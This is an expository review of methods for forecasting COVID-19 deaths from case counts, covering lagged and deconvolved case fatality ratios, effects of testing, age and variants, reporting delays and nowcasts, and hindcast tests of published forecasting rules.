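A wrong ratio doesn't always give a wrong forecast. The fixed-lag forecast multiplies the lagged ratio by today's cases. If the true CFR is constant, the forecast is on average:

CFR × *A* today × cases today

One lag later, today will be the lag day, so the expected number of deaths is:

CFR × *A* one lag later × cases today

Dividing one by the other removes both the CFR and the case count:

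forecast ÷ expected deaths = *A* today ÷ *A* one lag later

While cases grow or shrink at a steady rate, *A* stays the same and the forecast is correct, however wrong the ratio is. That is why a ratio of 2.13% gave the right forecast of 57.8 deaths in the steady-growth example. The growth rate has to hold until the last day on which new cases could contribute to deaths on the target date.

Now suppose that cases peak today at 2,718 and then fall as fast as they rose. Ten days from now there will be 1,649 cases instead of 4,482, and expected deaths 20 days from now are:

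0.02 × (¼ × 1,649 + ½ × 2,718 + ¼ × 1,649) = 43.7

The forecast is still 57.8, which is 32% too high. The error arises because *A* falls from 1.064 to 0.803 over the 20 days, and 1.064/0.803 ≈ 1.32.

The whole excess of about 14 deaths comes from people who were not yet cases at the time of the forecast. The forecast implicitly includes 22.4 deaths among them, but only 8.2 occur. A forecaster who knew the true CFR and the full delay distribution, but expected cases to keep growing, would also have predicted 57.8.

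The table continues the same wave. Cases stop falling 30 days after the peak, at 607 a day. The true CFR is 2% throughout.

| Day of forecast | Cases that day | *A* | Lagged ratio | Forecast for 20 days later | Expected deaths | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days before peak | 1,000 | 1.064 | 2.13% | 21.3 | 21.3 | 0% |
| Peak | 2,718 | 1.064 | 2.13% | 57.8 | 43.7 | +32% |
| 20 days after peak | 1,000 | 0.803 | 1.61% | 16.1 | 21.3 | −24% |
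| 50 days after peak | 607 | 1.162 | 2.32% | 14.1 | 12.1 | +16% |

The forecast made at the peak has the largest error, although its ratio is more accurate than those used 20 and 50 days later. This pattern extends beyond the example because, as Goldwasser points out, *A* is lowest one lag after the peak, which is the target date of a forecast made on the peak day. The later errors are also smaller in absolute terms, at about five and two deaths a day, because there are fewer cases.

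A change in the CFR does not cancel in the same way. If every fatal case has the same delay, then:

forecast ÷ expected deaths = CFR one lag ago ÷ CFR today

If the CFR falls from 2.4% to 2% over one lag, the forecast is 20% too high, however case counts change. If the CFR keeps falling by the same proportion over each lag, every forecast is 20% too high, and a forecaster who checks past forecasts can correct for the error. Checking past forecasts doesn't help anticipate a sudden change in the CFR.

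The simulated errors in the ratio therefore don't translate directly into errors in death forecasts, which Goldwasser did not score. In the simulation with a constant 10% ratio and long delays, *A* reached 1.5 when admissions levelled out in spring 2022. A fixed-lag forecast made then would have been 50% too high if admissions had stayed level until *A* returned to 1, but correct if *A* had still been 1.5 one lag later.

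### Estimating every day's ratio by deconvolution

Each day's deaths come from cases on many earlier days, and the CFR may have differed between those days. Deconvolution works backwards from the deaths to estimate a separate CFR for each of those days. However, there are more unknown CFRs than daily death counts, so many series of CFRs fit the deaths equally well, and the analyst needs a rule for choosing among them.

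The penalty on day-to-day changes that Qu and Lee applied to each age group comes from Qu, Lee and Lam's *A novel method to monitor COVID-19 fatality rate in real-time* (2022). The method chooses the daily CFRs that minimise:

½ × sum over days of (deaths − expected deaths)² + λ × sum over days of |CFR that day − CFR the day before|

λ sets the strength of the penalty. When λ is zero, only the fit to deaths matters, and a very large λ forces the CFR to be constant. Qu and colleagues choose the λ with the smallest squared error among those that keep every daily CFR between 0 and 1. Because a weaker penalty always fits past deaths at least as well, this is in effect the weakest penalty that avoids impossible CFRs. Choosing λ this way doesn't test how well the estimates would predict future deaths.

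They tested the method on six simulated patterns of the CFR over 200 days, with 1,000 runs of each. In one pattern, the CFR rose to 10% on day 80 and fell below 2% by day 200. The method's average estimates followed the true CFR closely in all six patterns. The crude ratio and the delay-adjusted estimate of a single constant CFR largely missed the later fall. Assuming an average delay of 10 or 18 days instead of the true 15.4 made only a small difference, mostly early in the outbreak.

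This was a fairly easy test. Simulated cases stayed between 2,500 and 3,000 a day, nothing like the rise and fall of an Omicron wave, and both rival methods assume a constant CFR. Averaging over 1,000 runs also hides how far off a single estimate could be. Qu and colleagues report similar results with other case curves, including real German cases for the 200 days up to January 2022, but give no figures for them.

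Based on Germany's actual deaths, the estimated case fatality ratio (CFR) peaked at about 5.2% in April 2020, 4.6% in January 2021 and 2.4% in July 2021. The crude ratio stayed at around 3% from December 2020 onwards. The true CFR is unknown, but if it varied even half as much as these estimates suggest, a single cumulative figure is a poor guide to the deaths that new cases will cause.

Goldwasser notes that the method of Qu and colleagues is unstable for the most recent cases, which matter most to a forecaster. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore changed it in several ways. They replaced the squared error with a measure of fit based on the Poisson distribution, which allows for larger misses on days with more deaths. They also replaced the penalty with a more general one called trend filtering. Its simplest version penalises changes in the CFR, as before, and gives a series of flat steps.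 The next version penalises changes in slope:

λ × sum over days of |CFR the day after − 2 × CFR that day + CFR the day before|

Penalizing the absolute values of the changes in slope makes most of those changes exactly zero, so the estimate is a series of straight lines that bend on only a few days. Another version gives smooth curves. The estimate can stay straight for months and then turn quickly, whereas a moving average smooths every period by the same amount. To choose the penalty's weight, λ, the researchers leave out every fifth day's deaths, estimate the CFRs from the rest, and test how well each λ predicts the missing deaths. They repeat this until they have left out each day once, then choose the λ that predicts best.

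They smooth the latest days further by adding a second penalty, on the squared change from one day to the next. This makes the current estimate more stable but slower to show a real change.

### How much deconvolution helps

Goldwasser and colleagues tested their method on simulated deaths. For estimates made in hindsight, which can also use later deaths, they report an average error about 15% lower than the convolutional ratio's and 55% lower than the lagged ratio's. In real time, the error was 11 to 17% lower than the convolutional ratio's and 24 to 29% lower than the lagged ratio's, depending on the version of the penalty. Gains in forecasting should be closer to these real-time figures. The version with flat steps was more accurate in real time than those with more flexible curves.

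The ratios in this comparison were also smoother than those most analysts use. The researchers used the data to choose the smoothing window for each ratio, and in real time they nearly always chose the maximum of four weeks. With shorter windows, the ratios did much worse and the advantage of deconvolution grew. But a four-week average is slow to reveal a new variant or a change in treatment, and detecting such changes is a main reason to estimate the ratio in real time.

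The right answer is known in tests with simulated deaths, but these tests favoured deconvolution in some respects. The deaths were generated with the same convolution formula that the method assumes. Each variant had a fixed ratio, so the true ratio changed only as one variant replaced another, which suits a method designed for long stable periods and occasional shifts. The main tests also supplied the true delays, which no forecaster would have, though deconvolution kept most of its advantage when delays changed from variant to variant.

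Data for Pennsylvania are consistent with the simulations. In the winter wave of early 2021, the real-time ratios rose to about 40%, while the deconvolution estimate stayed near 30%, in line with the retrospective estimates from all the methods. In April 2022, as the Omicron wave passed, the ratios rose again but the deconvolution estimate did not. Agreement with later estimates is some evidence of accuracy, but those estimates could share some of the same errors.

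The method still needs a delay distribution from another source, and it gives no confidence intervals, so a forecaster who wants a range for future deaths would have to account for the uncertainty in the ratio some other way.

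## What surveillance records show about changing ratios, delays and counts

Simulations show how a death forecast responds when the case fatality ratio (CFR) or the delay to death changes, but not how much these change in practice. Records from the COVID-19 pandemic show that the CFR could double within a few months. Typical delays differed between places by more than a week, and the first count of a day's deaths was sometimes only half the final figure.

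### Testing

Testing usually changes along with other factors, so its effect on the CFR is hard to isolate. In one well-documented case, Italy in early 2020, testing seems to have been a main cause of a high CFR. Most of the people tested there had symptoms that usually required hospital care. Barone-Adesi, Ragazzoni and Schmid (2020), in *Investigating the Determinants of High Case-Fatality Rate for Coronavirus Disease 2019*, concluded that this selective testing explained an important part of the gap between Italy's CFR and other countries' CFRs.

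*Analysis of the Fatality Rate in Relation to Testing Capacity* (Vicentini, Bazzolo and colleagues, 2020) covers the first 50 days of the Italian epidemic, from 24 February to 13 April. The CFR and the share of tests that were positive rose together until 25 March. A rising positive share usually means that testing is falling behind infections, so the authorities were probably missing more and more cases.

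Italy then tested many more people, but the crude CFR did not fall, partly because patients diagnosed earlier were still dying. To avoid this delay, Vicentini and colleagues fitted curves to cases and deaths and divided the predicted final deaths by the predicted final cases. According to the review *Modeling the change in European and US COVID-19 death rates*, this expected CFR levelled off and began to fall from the 40th day. In the last ten days, the share of positive tests also fell. The timing is consistent with increased testing lowering the expected CFR, but that ratio depends on extrapolated curves, and patient care may have improved at the same time.

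Evidence from France comes closer to isolating the effect of testing. During the spring 2020 lockdown, regional health agencies set their own testing policies while most other measures were national. *Estimating the impact of virus testing strategies* (Terriau, Albertini and colleagues, 2021) compared neighbouring departments on opposite sides of regional borders. One more test per hospital admission was associated with a drop of about 0.15 percentage points in deaths per admission, which averaged about 16%. This effect is small, but a ratio based on admissions leaves out the mild cases that extra testing finds. Testing probably lowers the CFR much more by adding mild cases to the count than by helping patients survive.

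*COVID-19 case fatality risk by age and gender* (Undurraga, Chowell and Mizumoto, 2021) estimated Chile's national CFR, correcting for deaths still to come. The estimate peaked at 9.9% in June 2020, when laboratories could not meet demand and a third of tests were positive, and was lowest on 31 August, at 3.7%. Each estimate averages over all cases so far, so the CFR of new cases probably fell even further. Strained testing may not explain the whole change, because infections had also spread from wealthy districts of Santiago to poorer ones, and by the end of June 95% of the city's intensive care beds were full.

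*The Global Case-Fatality Rate of COVID-19 Has Been Declining Since May 2020* found that the number of tests had little effect on the global ratio, especially after April 2020. A country's share of people aged 65 and over had a larger effect. This is some evidence that testing was not the main cause of the worldwide decline, but the number of tests is a poor measure of the share of infections detected, because ten thousand tests will find a much larger share in a small outbreak than in a large one.

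### The age of the cases

The Australian state of Victoria has unusually good data on fatality by age because its 2020 outbreak ended. The state recorded no new cases for 42 days up to 10 December, so every patient's outcome was effectively known and the crude CFR needed no correction for recent cases. *Estimating age-specific COVID-19 fatality risk and time to death* (Marschner, 2021) reports 820 deaths among 20,344 cases, a crude CFR of 4.0%. Only four of the dead were under 50. People aged 80 and over made up 9% of cases and 79% of deaths.

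The table compares crude CFRs in Victoria with those in Chile up to the end of August 2020.

| Age | Victoria | Chile, men | Chile, women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59 | 0.6% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| 60–69 | 2.2% | 9.7% | 6.1% |
| 70–79 | 14.4% | 26.9% | 17.2% |
| 80 and over | 35.2% | 53.6% | 39.1% |

Small changes in the ages of cases can therefore change the overall CFR greatly. In Victoria, people over 80 accounted for 2.7% of cases in the first wave and 9.5% in the second. Across both waves, the CFR averaged 35.2% above that age and 0.95% below it. If those rates held in each wave, the shift in age alone raised the overall CFR from 1.9% to 4.2%. A forecaster who applied the first wave's CFR to the second would have predicted fewer than half of the deaths.

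Splitting the forecast by age solves that problem only if the ratios come from the same place and period. For people in their sixties, Chile's CFR was nearly three times Victoria's among women and more than four times among men. Chile's crude CFR was a misleadingly low 1.2% in the first two months, when the world average was 6.5%, because most early cases were between 20 and 60 years old and many lived in well-off areas.

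The ratio also rose quickly in the United Kingdom in autumn 2020. Zhao, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring the Association between the Risk of COVID-19 Case Fatality and N501Y*, used a convolution to estimate that it rose from 1.0% in September to 2.2% in November and then stayed there. The Alpha variant can't explain this, since viruses with its N501Y mutation made up less than 5% of samples until November. Zhao and colleagues suspect the colder weather. A spread of infections from young adults to older people is at least as plausible an explanation, but their data did not include age.

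### Variants, vaccination and treatment

Over the whole pandemic, the CFR fell by a factor of about five. *Case fatality rates of COVID-19 during epidemic periods of variants of concern* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) pooled studies from around the world by the variant dominant at the time. The table gives the paper's estimates, with the figures for the original virus and for each continent taken from CIDRAP's news report *Among SARS-CoV-2 variants, Beta had highest death rate, meta-analysis suggests*.

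| Dominant virus | Pooled CFR | Range across continents |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.6% | 1.8% (Oceania) to 5.5% (South America) |
| Alpha | 2.6% | 1.4% (Europe) to 4.4% (Asia) |
| Beta | 4.2% | not reported |
| Gamma | 3.6% | not reported |
| Delta | 2.0% | 1.1% (Europe) to 3.5% (Africa) |
| Omicron | 0.7% | under 1% (most continents) to 1.7% (Africa) |

The periods these figures describe differed in more than the virus. The CFR was 4.9% in studies where fewer than 30% of participants were fully vaccinated and 0.6% where more than 60% were. It was 0.9% in studies where fewer than 10% of participants were older than 60 and 4.7% where more than 20% were. Xia and colleagues warn against direct comparisons for this reason. The CFR during the Delta period was also three times as high in Africa as in Europe, so a forecaster could not safely use the global figure for a variant.

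Patient records from New England show how much changes in who is infected can lower the fatality ratio. *Estimates of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.2 Subvariant Severity in New England* reports that 0.7% of detected Delta cases died in hospital within 30 days, compared with 0.4% for the first Omicron viruses and 0.3% for the later BA.2 subvariant. After adjustment for age, other illnesses, vaccination, treatment and earlier infection, the odds of death were 2.1 times as high with Delta as with BA.2, and 2.2 times as high with the first Omicron viruses. Delta and early Omicron therefore looked about equally deadly after adjustment, although the raw ratio had nearly halved. A death forecast still needs the raw ratio, even though the adjusted comparison is better for judging the virus.

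National counts are too imprecise to show quickly how severe a new variant is. Zhao and colleagues estimated that cases with the N501Y mutation were 18% more likely to die, but the 95% interval ran from 60% less likely to more than three times as likely. They cite a study of over two million individual British infections that found a significantly higher risk with Alpha.

Vaccination and better treatment should both lower the CFR, but daily counts can't separate their effects. *Clinical characterisation, treatment outcomes, and case fatality risk of patements*, a study of hospital patients in Dhaka, found 37% lower fatality among the vaccinated, with an interval from 1% to 60%. Yet the share of patients who died was about the same in the Omicron wave (10.7%) as in the first wave (9.6%). More patients left hospital against medical advice during Omicron, so the study may have missed some deaths.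 Still, deaths per hospital patient don't necessarily fall at the same rate as deaths per confirmed case, because the people ill enough for hospital differ from wave to wave.

### How long patients took to die

Marschner also estimated the delay from diagnosis to death in Victoria, without records linking the two dates for individual patients. Like Farooq and colleagues, he fitted a convolution to daily cases and deaths, but separately for each age group. The result was a gamma distribution with a mean of 18.1 days and a standard deviation of 11 days. One death in ten came more than 33 days after diagnosis. The mean was between 17 and 19 days in every age group, so there was no sign that older patients died sooner. The dates of death came from the state's daily announcements, so the 18.1-day mean may include a little reporting delay.

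The Australian government used models with an assumed mean delay of 13 days, based on patients in Wuhan. With a single lag and cases growing by 5% a day, using 13 days instead of 18 would make the estimated CFR 22% too low. This error cancels out of the forecast while growth is steady, but after cases peak, the forecast would turn down about five days before deaths did.

Delays for other countries were often guesses too. For the United Kingdom, Zhao and colleagues took a published average of 20 days from symptoms to death and subtracted another of seven days from symptoms to case report, which left 13 days from report to death. Undurraga and colleagues dated Chile's cases by report but used a delay of 10.1 days that was measured from hospital admission to death. Their estimated CFR for men over 80 at one point exceeded 99%, which is not credible. The authorities may have missed many older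 cases, or fatal cases may have been reported much closer to death than the model assumed. Cases were also reported close to death in Italy, where the best-fitting lag was only four days.

The time from death to death report varied even more. The CDC's median for older Americans was 23 days. In England, about 60% of deaths among people aged 75 and over reached the authorities within two days, according to *Nowcasting COVID‐19 deaths in England by age and region* (Seaman, Samartsidis and colleagues, 2022). Reporting was much slower in Sweden. *Nowcasting COVID-19 Statistics Reported with Delay* (Altmejd, Rocklöv and Wallin, 2023) found that 7% of Swedish deaths appeared in the first two days of reporting and 21% in the first four. The equivalent figure for the United Kingdom was about 62%.

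These delays also changed within a few weeks. Sweden reported about 30% of the deaths that occurred on 2 April 2020 within two working days, but only about 10% of those that occurred on 18 May. Altmejd and colleagues think reporting slowed because offices had gone back to normal working hours. A forecaster who estimated the total delay in April and used it in May would have expected death reports too early, even if patients were dying as quickly as before.

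### Weekends, backlogs and revisions

Fewer deaths entered the English count on Sundays and Mondays, and this drop grew over time. In late March 2020, the odds that a pending death report for someone aged 75 or over would arrive on a Sunday were about 0.6 times the odds for a Saturday. By late June, they were 0.12 times the Saturday odds. A fixed weekday correction estimated in March would therefore have been badly wrong by late June. A seven-day average avoids most of this problem, but it doesn't remove the effect of public holidays.

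Averaging doesn't remove a batch of old deaths either. In the earlier example of a region with 40 deaths a day, cases rose from 2,000 to 3,000 a day in two weeks and the forecast was 60 deaths. Suppose the region now adds 140 old deaths to one day's count. The seven-day average rises to 60 deaths, the lagged ratio rises from 2% to 3%, and the forecast becomes 90. It stays too high until the batch leaves the seven-day window.

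Irregular case reporting was very common. In *Trend estimation and short-term forecasting of COVID-19 cases and deaths worldwide*, Krymova, Béjar and colleagues (2021) looked for countries with case counts regular enough to test forecasts fairly. They excluded 52 countries that reported on fewer than 70% of days, 39 with gaps of more than five days, and the 20 with the most outliers, which left only 80.

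Krymova and colleagues repaired the data before forecasting. When a country reported nothing at the weekend and a large number on Monday, they spread that number evenly over the missing days. They replaced a negative count with the count from a week earlier, adjusted for recent growth, and scaled down all previous counts to keep the total correct. The scaling is a sensible default, but it assumes that the error was spread evenly over the past. If the authorities had removed deaths from a single month, the counts for every other month would be slightly too low.

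Changing the definition of a counted death can alter a whole series. On 12 August 2020, England's public health agency began to count only deaths within 28 days of a positive test. If delays were like those Marschner found in Victoria, this limit would exclude about one death in six. A CFR estimated under the old rule would therefore be too high for forecasting the new series, even if the disease had not changed.

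### Report dates and death dates

Deaths in England peaked on 9 April 2020 by date of death but on 22 April by date of report. A forecast of a 9 April peak would have been correct for the first series and 13 days early for the second. Forecasters can avoid this confusion by stating in advance which series they are predicting.

Counts by date of death can be far too low for the most recent days. At a press conference on 8 May 2020, Sweden's Public Health Agency reported 69 deaths for 28 April, a number that later rose to 83. A forecast of 83 would have looked 20% too high on 8 May but turned out to be correct. At the peak of the first wave, Swedish deaths initially seemed to level off at around 60 a day, but the final figure was close to 120. Calculating a lagged ratio from the early count would have halved both the CFR and the forecast.

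Counts by report date avoid this shortfall, but they show real changes in the trend late, and reporting delays over a holiday can look like a fall in deaths. They let forecasters check a prediction sooner, but counts by date of death show the course of the epidemic more accurately.

### How nowcasts correct the latest days

The simplest nowcast of recent deaths divides the number reported so far by the share usually reported in that time. On 29 June 2020, English authorities knew of nine people aged 75 and over who had died on 27 June. Since 60% of deaths in this group were normally reported within two days, the estimate would be 9 ÷ 0.6, or 15.

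Seaman and colleagues' model estimated 63 deaths for 27 June, with a wide 95% interval of roughly 45 to 90. It accounted for 27 June being a Saturday and for the few reports that arrive on Sundays and Mondays. It also assumed that deaths change smoothly from day to day, and the estimates for the preceding days were all above 60. The model lets reporting delays drift over time and allows for days with unusually few reports, such as Tuesday 26 May, the day after a public holiday. Six weeks later, when reports were almost complete, 19 of the 21 most recent daily counts lay within their intervals.

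They repeated the exercise every five days until the end of March 2021, for England and each of its seven regions, producing 448 nowcasts. The average error was below 8% of average daily deaths in nearly every group. The exception was the previous day's deaths among people under 45 in the regions, where there were only 0.4 deaths a day and the estimates were 17% too high. Overestimates and underestimates cancel in these averages, so a single nowcast could be much further off. It is more informative to check how often the 95% intervals contained the true number, which was 88 to 99% of the time, with the lowest figure for people aged 75 and over in England as a whole.

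Altmejd and colleagues borrowed their method from ecology, where researchers estimate an animal population by trapping and removing animals day after day. If they know what share of the animals each day's traps catch, they can estimate the original population from the catches. The same method can estimate how many people died on a given day from the number of those deaths in each daily report. In a simplified example, 10% of deaths normally appear in the first report and 5% in the second. If each report contains 20 deaths, the most likely total is 275, with a 95% interval from 207 to 368. The full model also allows for different types of day and measures delay in working days, since few Swedish deaths were reported at weekends.

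The model was more accurate and gave narrower intervals than a simple benchmark that added the average number of late reports from the previous two weeks, mainly in the first few days after a death date. With only one day of reports, the model scored 4.9 points better in Sweden and 52 points better in the United Kingdom on a measure that rewards both accuracy and precision. The advantage fell below one point after about 12 days in Sweden and seven in the United Kingdom. A forecaster who can wait a week or two for the data therefore gains little from the more complex model.

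Such a nowcast corrects the deaths used to estimate the CFR, but it doesn't fix errors in the case count or predict how the ratio will change. It also requires an archive of the figures the authorities reported each day, so Altmejd and colleagues had to save the Swedish figures daily.

### When cases and deaths part ways

In Egypt, confirmed cases hardly changed in November and December 2021, while deaths rose and then fell. Krymova and colleagues cite this as an example of why they gave up forecasting deaths from lagged cases, one of their first approaches, and instead extended the recent trend in deaths.

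When cases are level, the fixed-lag forecast equals today's deaths for any lag, so it would have been too low while deaths rose and too high while they fell. A convolution with a constant CFR also predicts level deaths, whatever the delay distribution. Only a change in the CFR, in the delays or in the way Egypt counted cases or deaths could have produced the rise and fall.

Krymova and colleagues don't establish which of these it was. They mention that the virus can move between more and less vulnerable groups, that some countries changed their testing and reporting policies quickly, and that new variants appeared. Limited testing could also produce this pattern, because when laboratories are working at full capacity, confirmed cases stay level while infections and deaths rise. The example shows that the link between cases and deaths can fail completely, but not how often it does. Krymova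 and colleagues also note that forecasts from cases had worked particularly well in the United States.

### Which daily series remain

The worldwide daily series behind most of this research have ended. Araújo, Ramalhete and colleagues (2024) point out in *Early Mortality Prediction in Intensive Care Unit Patients* that Johns Hopkins University stopped its daily updates on 10 March 2023 and WHO moved to weekly updates that August. In 2025, Our World in Data was still publishing weekly deaths based on WHO figures. Some national agencies may still publish daily counts in 2026, but there is no sign that a global daily series of cases and deaths has resumed.

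Forecasters can still use the method with weekly data, but less precisely, because a delay of 18 days has to be rounded to two or three weeks. If cases are growing by 5% a day, a two-week lag makes the estimated CFR 18% too low and a three-week lag makes it 16% too high. Forecasters may also notice a turning point up to a week later, but weekly totals remove the ordinary weekend dips.

Uneven testing is probably a bigger obstacle than the loss of daily detail. Between May 2023 and August 2024, Portugal's cumulative count of COVID-19 deaths grew by 8%, compared with about 2% in the European Union and worldwide. Araújo and colleagues suggest that Portugal may have recorded deaths more completely because it kept testing vulnerable people. If countries now differ this much in whom they test, a CFR from one is of little use in another, and even a country's own past ratio may no longer apply.

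## Tests of fitted rules on past data

A rule that fits past deaths well may still forecast badly if fatality ratios or delays change within weeks. Researchers can test the rule by fitting it to data from one period and comparing its predictions with deaths in a later period that was not used for fitting. These after-the-fact forecasts are called hindcasts. Several published COVID-19 hindcasts cover only one wave and include no baseline forecast for comparison, so their small errors are hard to interpret.

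### The delayed elasticity method

Hierro, Garzón and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting mortality for Covid-19 in the US using the delayed elasticity method*, fitted a straight line to the logarithms of total deaths and of total cases some days earlier. They used 26 days of American data, from 4 to 29 March 2020, and tried lags of 1 to 10 days. A lag of nine days gave the smallest error over the next three days, with this rule:

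log(total deaths) = 0.3695 + 0.7839 × log(total cases nine days earlier)

The second number is an elasticity, meaning that a 1% rise in total cases predicts a 0.78% rise in total deaths nine days later. If deaths were a constant share of earlier cases, the elasticity would be 1. Because it is lower, the implied ratio of deaths to earlier cases falls as the epidemic grows, from 53% at 100 cases to 20% at 10,000 and 10% at 218,000. The disease can't have changed that much in a month. Testing was probably expanding and finding more mild cases, and the elasticity reflects part of that change.

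On the three held-out days, the predicted totals were within 2% of the count. But Hierro and colleagues had used those days to choose the lag, so the first independent test starts on 2 April. For 10 April, the last date the rule could forecast from cases known on 1 April, it predicted 22,149 deaths, 5% below the count of 23,362.

The elasticity rule's result is good for a month of very fast growth. Assuming daily deaths stayed at their 1 April level would have given a total of about 17,000, 27% too low. For the week ending 10 April, the elasticity rule predicted an average of 1,885 deaths a day, and the actual average was 2,007. A fixed-lag forecast with the same nine-day lag and seven-day averages would have predicted about 2,630.

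Percentage errors look smaller for cumulative totals than for new deaths, because the totals include deaths that had already happened. The predicted total for 7 April was 4.7% too low, but the predicted rise from the previous day was 35% too low (1,675 deaths instead of 2,571). For Germany, the delay model in *Analysing pandemics in phase-space* (2024) predicted a first-wave total of 7,424 deaths as of 10 April 2020, when 2,736 people had died. The count reached 8,914 by 22 June, so the predicted total was 17% too low and the predicted number of deaths after 10 April was 24% too low.

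Hierro and colleagues also kept their March equation unchanged until the end of August, and the predicted total stayed within 10% of the count until 1 July. Each prediction used the actual cases of nine days earlier, so these were nine-day forecasts rather than a three-month one. Staying within 10% was also easy by then, because once 100,000 people have died, a forecast that misses half of a week's 5,000 deaths puts the total off by only 2.5%.

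### Why a high R-squared is weak evidence

R-squared is the share of the variation in a series that a fitted line accounts for, and 1 is a perfect fit. The elasticity rule had an R-squared of 0.98, but its fitted totals were 64% too high on 16 March and 12% to 19% too low from 24 to 28 March. Total deaths rose more than 300-fold over the 26 days, so even large percentage errors hardly lower the R-squared.

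Almost any two steadily rising series will fit each other well. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of total deaths against the calendar date, with no case data, has an R-squared of 0.99 over the same 26 days and is within 5% of the count on each of the three held-out days. But it predicts about 58,000 total deaths for 10 April, two and a half times the actual number. Growth slowed in April, and the case counts already reflected some of that slowdown, while the date could not. Neither the R-squared nor the three held-out days would have shown which of the two rules was useful.

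Testing on data withheld at random can also overstate a rule's accuracy. *Pandemic velocity*, which describes a machine-learning model of American deaths, reports an R-squared of 0.96 on such data but calls this estimate overly optimistic. Observations from the same place and nearby dates are not independent, and the model's inputs included recent deaths as well as recent cases.

A rule that closely fits one wave may not hold in the next. Svensson, Rodriguez and Padin (2021), in *Predictability of COVID-19-related morbidity and mortality based on model estimations*, concluded from Swedish data for 2020 that deaths are predictable from the weekly percentage of confirmed cases. With a two-week delay, the R-squared was 0.74 from March to August and 0.97 from September to December. But each extra percentage point was associated with 33 more deaths a week in the first period and 44 in the second.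 A forecaster who applied the first slope in the autumn would have underestimated the effect of each extra point by a quarter. The best-fitting delay also changed, from one week to two or three. Svensson and colleagues did not test the rule fitted to the first period on data from the second.

### The logistic-curve method

Scitovski, Sabo and Ungar (2022), in *A method for forecasting the number of hospitalized and deceased*, first smooth the case counts by fitting an S-shaped logistic curve to total cases since the start of a wave:

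total cases on day *t* = *a* ÷ (1 + *b* × e^(−*ct*))

Here *a* is the final size of the wave, and *b* and *c* set its timing and speed. The slope of the curve gives a smooth series of daily cases. The second step fits daily deaths to that series:

deaths on day *t* = *u* + α × (daily cases on the curve τ days earlier)

The method estimates the delay τ, the fatal share α and a constant number of daily deaths *u*, and then forecasts τ days ahead. The forecasts therefore rely on cases already recorded.

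One test used Croatia's third wave, which began on 20 February 2021, with the curve refitted on each day from 10 April to 5 May. The average delay was 12.84 days and the average fatal share was 1.74%. This share is not a full case fatality ratio (CFR), because the constant *u* accounted for about 15% of predicted deaths in the two forecasts described in detail.

The table compares those two forecasts with a simple no-change forecast, which repeats the method's own fitted deaths for the last day of data.

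| Last day of data | Fitted delay | Predicted deaths over that delay | Actual deaths | No-change forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 April | 17 days | 756 (+3%) | 732 | about 690 (−5%) |
| 25 April | 11 days | 453 (−6%) | 483 | about 480 (−1%) |

A forecast of no change did about as well as the forecasts with errors of 3% and 6%, because deaths were close to their peak and changing slowly. Scitovski and colleagues write that predictions closely followed actual deaths for almost every starting date after 10 April, but they give no baseline for comparison. A test that began a month earlier, when deaths were rising, would have been more informative.

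The fitted delay fell from 17 to 11 days because the fitted case curve changed, so the drop is not good evidence that patients were dying sooner. Between the two dates, the estimated size of the wave grew from about 96,000 to 121,000 cases, and the peak of the case curve moved about six days later. The delay shortened by about the same amount, so the predicted peak in deaths stayed at 24 or 25 April. The delay's dependence on the case curve didn't harm the forecasts much, but it makes the average delay of 12.84 days a poor guide to how long patients survived.

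### Tests against rival models

In *Fast and Accurate Forecasting of COVID-19 Deaths Using the SIkJα Model*, Srivastava, Xu and Prasanna (2020) describe a rule that predicts a day's deaths from the cases of the past two weeks:

deaths = θ₁ × cases in the latest week + θ₂ × cases in the week before

The researchers estimated the two weights separately for each American state, generally from the last 50 days of data. Their method works like a convolution with weekly steps, except that they fitted the weights directly to the data. They then compared their two-week forecasts from 10 May to 28 June 2020 with those of seven models that the CDC was using.

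The comparison used the root mean squared error, which penalises large misses heavily. For weekly deaths, the rule's average error was 75 on Johns Hopkins data, compared with 84 and 106 for the two rivals that used it. On *New York Times* data, the rule's error was 74.2, and the best of three rivals had an error of 73.8. On USAFacts data, the rule's error was 78, compared with 121 and 186 for its rivals. The three sources disagreed by more than 150 deaths in some states, so Srivastava and colleagues were right to compare models only on the data each had used.

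The rule's success in these results depended on a good case forecast as well as on the link between cases and deaths, because both weeks of cases in the formula are predictions when the forecast is 14 days ahead. The results also lack a no-change baseline.

Robert, Chapman and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting subnational incidence of COVID-19 cases and deaths in EU countries*, ran a longer test in Czechia, France and Italy. They made forecasts from 25 weekly dates between 29 October 2022 and 22 April 2023, refitting the model each time without using later dates. They estimate the CFR by the lagged ratio, with a three-week lag, for each region and, in Czechia and France, each age group. A regression then adjusts it:

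future CFR = latest CFR + α + β × (change in cases three weeks earlier)

The change in cases covers the same number of weeks as the forecast. This lets the CFR rise or fall with the epidemic, but it assumes the relation between the two stays constant. Forecasts up to three weeks ahead need only cases already reported, while a four-week forecast also needs predicted cases for the first week.

The table gives the median weighted interval score (WIS) for national deaths. Each cell shows the rule's score first, then the score of the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub's ensemble, which combined the forecasts of many teams. Lower scores are better.

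| Weeks ahead | Czechia | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 / 7.1 | 41.7 / 28.1 | 28.9 / 39.2 |
| 2 | 5.7 / 9.8 | 39.9 / 37.0 | 34.3 / 46.6 |
| 3 | 4.5 / 9.3 | 43.2 / 58.5 | 49.2 / 63.3 |
| 4 | 6.9 / 16.3 | 53.1 / 47.7 | 30.8 / 66.3 |

The rule had a lower median score than the ensemble in nine of the 12 comparisons. This is the best result among these hindcasts, because the ensemble is a demanding standard. However, ensemble forecasts were missing for some periods, so the medians may not cover the same weeks. The ensemble forecasts were also made in real time, while Robert and colleagues calculated theirs afterwards.

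The death forecasts lost less accuracy than the case forecasts as they looked further ahead. Between one and four weeks ahead, the median WIS for cases rose roughly three- to fourfold in each country, while for deaths it rose by 7% in Italy, 27% in France and 76% in Czechia. One would expect this if most of the people who will die in the next three weeks have already been counted as cases.

The rule's main failure was in France, where it missed the fall in deaths after the December 2022 outbreak. Its median error one week ahead was about 80 deaths, compared with 43 for the ensemble. The forecasts would have turned down too late if French deaths were following cases by less than three weeks, but a falling CFR could have had a similar effect. In Italy, the forecasts for individual regions tended to be too low. The intervals for Czech and French regions were better calibrated, partly because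 most weekly counts for a single age group and region were zero, which is easy to predict.

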